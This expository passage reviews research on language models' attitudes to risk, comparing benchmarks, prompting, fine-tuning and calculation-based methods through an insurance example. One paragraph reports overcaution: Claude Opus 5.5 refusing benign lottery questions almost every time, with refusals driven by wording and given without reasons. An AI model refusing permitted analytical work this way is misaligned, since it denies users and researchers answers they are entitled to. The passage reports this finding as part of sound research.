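At a 10% chance of a bill, the person in the second row should buy the basic plan and the people in the last two rows should buy the full plan, even though all three are risk-averse.

Steering a language model with such descriptions goes back to Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They assembled 62 scenarios about medical triage (deciding which patients to treat first). Each scenario tests one of six traits, such as fairness, and eight of the scenarios test risk aversion. Cognitive scientists wrote the possible answers and labelled each as high or low on the trait. The model receives a definition of the trait and an instruction to choose like someone who is high or low on it.

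Risk aversion is defined as a tendency to avoid uncertainty and to prefer actions whose expected outcomes vary less. A risk-averse person may accept a "somewhat lower total expected value" for a smaller gap between the best and worst outcomes. Jana's choice depends on how much lower "somewhat lower" is. The size of the gap also doesn't reflect how likely each outcome is. If her chance of a bill fell from 10% to 1%, the basic plan could still cost her anything from 1,000 to 11,000 euros, but it would be only as bad for her as a certain cost of about 1,580 euros, so she should buy it.

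The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chose the intended answer 83% of the time for the high versions of the traits and 86% for the low ones, compared with about half without instruction. Risk aversion was among the harder traits. Hu and colleagues designed the labels to be obvious to people, so these results show that the model could tell a cautious answer from a bold one, but Jana needs more than that from a model.

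### Three imaginary insurance buyers

*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to insurance and compares it with an older kind of AI. Each question describes a household, including its medical history, work and sports, and offers four plans. The plans differ in costs such as the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to contribute. The systems had to choose for three imaginary buyers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1.

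The correct answers come from a neural network that assigned a risk tolerance to every option. The network learned from an earlier dataset that labelled two traits, risk tolerance and preference for a wide choice of services, as low or high. The researchers placed the four combinations on a single scale at 0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1, so a buyer's "risk tolerance" probably includes some of their preference for choice.

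The older system stores 5,000 solved questions. For each option in a new question, it finds the most similar stored cases, averages their risk tolerance, and picks the option whose average is closest to the buyer's. The language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, received a description of the buyer instead of a number. Each answered five times as that buyer and five times as the other two. The first five answers counted as votes for the options chosen and the other five as votes against, and the option with the highest total won.

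On 1,000 test questions per buyer, GPT-5 chose correctly 89.5% of the time, and GPT-4 and the older system each did so 89.2% of the time. All three did best for the most cautious buyer. The language models were also nearly perfect for the boldest buyer but did worse for the moderate one, for whom the older system was more accurate. If the language models' accuracy was close to 100% for both the most cautious and the boldest buyers, it must have been around 70% for the moderate one.

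Mainali and colleagues suspect that the problem is wording, because a risk tolerance of 0.5 is hard to describe without words that also fit 0 or 1. The voting method may also have contributed. Suppose plan B is right for both the moderate and the cautious buyer, and the moderate description produces three votes for B and two for C. If the cautious description then produces two votes for B, the method subtracts them from B's total, leaving one, and C wins. The moderate buyer's risk tolerance lies between those of other buyers, so her answers are the most likely to overlap with someone else's.

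The older system accepts any number, such as 0.3, which is an advantage over adjectives. But we can't tell from a risk tolerance of 0.3 on this scale how much Jana would pay to avoid a 10% chance of a large bill. No real buyers took part, and the scoring never weighs costs by their probabilities. The 89% is therefore the rate at which the systems reproduced the neural network's labels, and a real buyer might disagree with those labels.

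### The attitude a model brings with it

When an instruction doesn't specify an attitude to risk, a language model uses a default. Developers train chatbots with reward models fitted to single answers, so they did not set this default by asking people about lotteries. Several teams have now measured this default.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, published in November, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. A model that maximises its average payoff starts to prefer the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens, and a cautious model switches at a lower amount.

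OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards the average. The switching point was 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. They also became less sensitive to the answer format and the order of the options. Rewording the question, reordering the options or changing the answer format moved GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 by less than 0.2 tokens, but moved Claude Opus 5 by up to about one token. Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.5. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

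Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they calculate the average and act on it, which gives the same answer however someone phrases the question. Older models usually calculated the average correctly too, but more often departed from it because of details of the situation. For OpenAI's models, the share of analysed answers that took no account of the situation rose from 35% with GPT-4o to 93% with GPT-5.6. Two other language models classified the answers, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it decided. This kind of consistency would not help Jana, because a model that always goes by the average would recommend the basic plan to her every time.

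Five of the nine models tested became more cautious when told they were deciding for a human. Opus 5 switched at 8.0 tokens instead of 9.1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 7.8 instead of 9.6. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the same way for a human as for themselves. Some models therefore choose as if people were cautious and others don't, but neither approach is based on the particular person's attitude to risk.

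The models' caution also depended on the amount of money. With gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average for certainty when the average was 10 dollars, and about 15% when it was 10 million dollars. Sonnet 5, which had been risk-neutral with tokens, went from 10% to 24%. Under a logarithmic utility function, the share given up would be 13% at every amount, while under an exponential one with Jana's $a$ it would rise from almost nothing to almost 50%. Neither formula describes these models, so a test with small sums is a poor guide to how they would handle large ones.

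### When the situation changes the choice

In realistic scenarios on subjects such as crops, medicine and education, most models chose roughly according to the average outcome. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen scenarios. The most informative scenario concerned a teachers' pension fund that could take a guaranteed return or an equal chance of earning 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious here. In one answer, Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 6%, although it had calculated that the gamble earns 7% on average. It explained that the fund owes fixed pensions, so a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them.

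That argument amounts to inferring a utility function from what the money is for, and it may be good advice. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate such judgements about the value of further money from an attitude to risk. They also acknowledge that nearly all the gambles had equal odds, which matters more for insurance because Jana's problem is a 10% chance of a large loss. If language models overweight small probabilities, as people often do, the benchmark would not detect it. The choices were also rarely framed as giving up something certain, a framing that affects people strongly. Nobody has shown that answers about lotteries predict what a model will do when it acts on its own.

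Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused too many questions to be scored. In the basic task, it refused every time when the tokens were for itself and 69% of the time when they were for a human. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The refusals seem to depend more on wording than on the decision, and the safety filter's output included no reasons for them.

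Another study from 2026 seems to contradict the finding that recent models follow the average. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve of the models they tested were risk-averse. Each model chose between two portfolios described by their expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. The researchers fitted the score

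$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

in which a larger $\beta$ means more caution. The estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. GPT-4o, with a $\beta$ of 0.007, would tend to choose the first, and GPT-4o mini, with 0.004, the second.

Buchanan and Foster used older or smaller models than the benchmark did and made them answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. But their models did not have to calculate anything, because the question states the expected return. The subject of the questions probably matters more. Every question was about an annual investment portfolio, and the benchmark's otherwise neutral models also became cautious about investment. Stating the standard deviation in the question also implies that it should affect the choice.

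The same study found that the models ranked portfolios consistently but were sensitive to how the options were presented. When both options were identical, most models strongly favoured the one in a particular position. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects can reverse a choice only when the two options are close in value, but those are the choices where a user's exact attitude to risk matters.

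### Comparison with people

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people the same three tasks: steering a drone through wind, assigning patients an urgency level, and dividing money between safe and volatile assets. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. The researchers measured how bold each participant's decisions were at a given danger rating, which helps to separate participants who rate the danger lower from those who accept more of it.

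Five of the six models ranked in the same order of risk-taking in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, as it took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task was not significantly related to the order in the others. Sun and colleagues describe risk attitude as a stable property of most models, but this is tentative because it depends on excluding one of only six models after seeing the results.

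That result is compatible with the benchmark's finding that Opus 5's caution changes with the situation. A model can be more cautious than other models in every task and still be much more cautious with pensions than with crops. A stable ranking helps a company choose between models, but Jana needs a model with the right level of caution for her decision.

The models' attitudes to risk also fell within a narrow band near the middle of the human range. This comparison exaggerates the difference in spread, because six models will usually cover a narrower range than a hundred people even if their attitudes are just as varied. Still, a very cautious or very bold customer is unlikely to find a model that suits her by default, so someone will have to set the model's attitude deliberately.

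### Describing the attitude in the prompt

The easiest way to set a model's attitude to risk is to describe it in the prompt. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested this on six small models with a 13-question survey that financial planners use. An instruction to be cautious lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 26 to 15, and an instruction to be aggressive raised it to 42. For a small reasoning model that started at 25, the same instructions lowered the score only to 21 and raised it only to 31. Prompts shift a model's attitude in the intended direction, but the size of the shift depends on the model.

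The survey score is not a utility function either. One question offers a choice between 1,000 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 5,000, a 25% chance of 10,000 and a 5% chance of 100,000. The last option earns the highest score for risk tolerance, but its average payoff is also twice that of any other option, so someone who is neutral about risk would choose it.

A prompt can also include examples of the user's choices. Wang and colleagues got unstable results when they used such examples to make small models follow a target utility function. Examples had helped Ellis and Huang's AI system, but its task was different: predicting real people's choices.

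### Fine-tuning the model

Wang and colleagues fine-tune a model to follow a target utility function, which would ideally come from a survey of the user. A program generates pairs of lotteries and marks the one with the higher expected utility, and the model trains on these answers. Wang and colleagues report that this was the most stable and effective of the methods they compared. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of $\beta$, and report that its choices matched both targets with high precision.

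These results show that a small model can learn a precise trade-off, which a description in words did not achieve. But the training target must also reflect the person's preferences. The score that Buchanan and Foster used depends only on the average and the standard deviation. Suppose one plan costs nothing or 6,000 euros with equal probability, while another costs 2,000 euros plus a 10% chance of a further 10,000. Both the average cost and the standard deviation are 3,000 euros for each plan, so the two plans get the same score. To Jana, the first is as bad as paying about 4,200 euros for certain, and the second is as bad as paying about 5,560. A model could match its target perfectly and still rate the two plans as equal, even though the difference is worth about 1,360 euros to her.

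Fine-tuning is also awkward for individuals. An insurer could train one model for each of a few broad types of customer, but that brings back the problem of the labels. If Jana's attitude to risk changes, or she thinks the model reflects it incorrectly, she can't inspect the setting and correct it.

### Leaving the choice to a calculation

A third approach uses the language model only to supply the inputs to the calculation. The model reads the plan documents and Jana's medical history, lists the possible costs, and estimates their probabilities. A separate program then uses her utility function to compute the expected utility of each plan. To find $a$, the program could ask Jana for the most she would pay to remove a 10% chance of a 10,000-euro bill. An answer of 3,560 euros gives $a = 0.0003$, and a second question can test whether the curve fits her, as with Clara. If she can only give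 a range, the program can still compare the plans with the methods for partly known utility functions.

Asking a language model for utilities as well would spare Jana the questions, but the utilities would again contain the model's guess about her. The calculation at least makes that guess visible and shows which errors matter. If the model puts the chance of a bill at 5% instead of 10%, the calculation still favors the full plan, because for Jana the advice changes only below 3%. For someone with an $a$ of 0.0001, the same error would reverse the advice.

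The published evidence for this approach is indirect. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model list the relevant attributes of each option, such as the severity of an injury, and give each a value and a weight. The system discards attributes with very small weights, adds up the rest, and chooses the option with the highest total. With GPT-4o, it gave the intended answer on an expanded version of the triage scenarios 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best simple prompting method. On problems about which crop to grow or stock to buy, accuracy rose from 40% to 71%.

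Separating the parts of a decision therefore seems to help. But the system adds weighted attributes instead of multiplying probabilities by utilities, so it has the same weakness as the kidney score in which survival was one more fact about a patient. The goal in the crop and stock problems was to maximise profit, so those tests did not measure whether the system could follow a cautious farmer's preferences.

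The calculation also depends on the order of the questions. Yamin and colleagues' small models changed their probabilities when they were told how bad each error would be. If the model has already been told that Jana dreads a large bill, it may report a 15% chance instead of 10%, and the program would then count her caution twice. The model should therefore estimate the probabilities before it is given any information about her attitude to risk.
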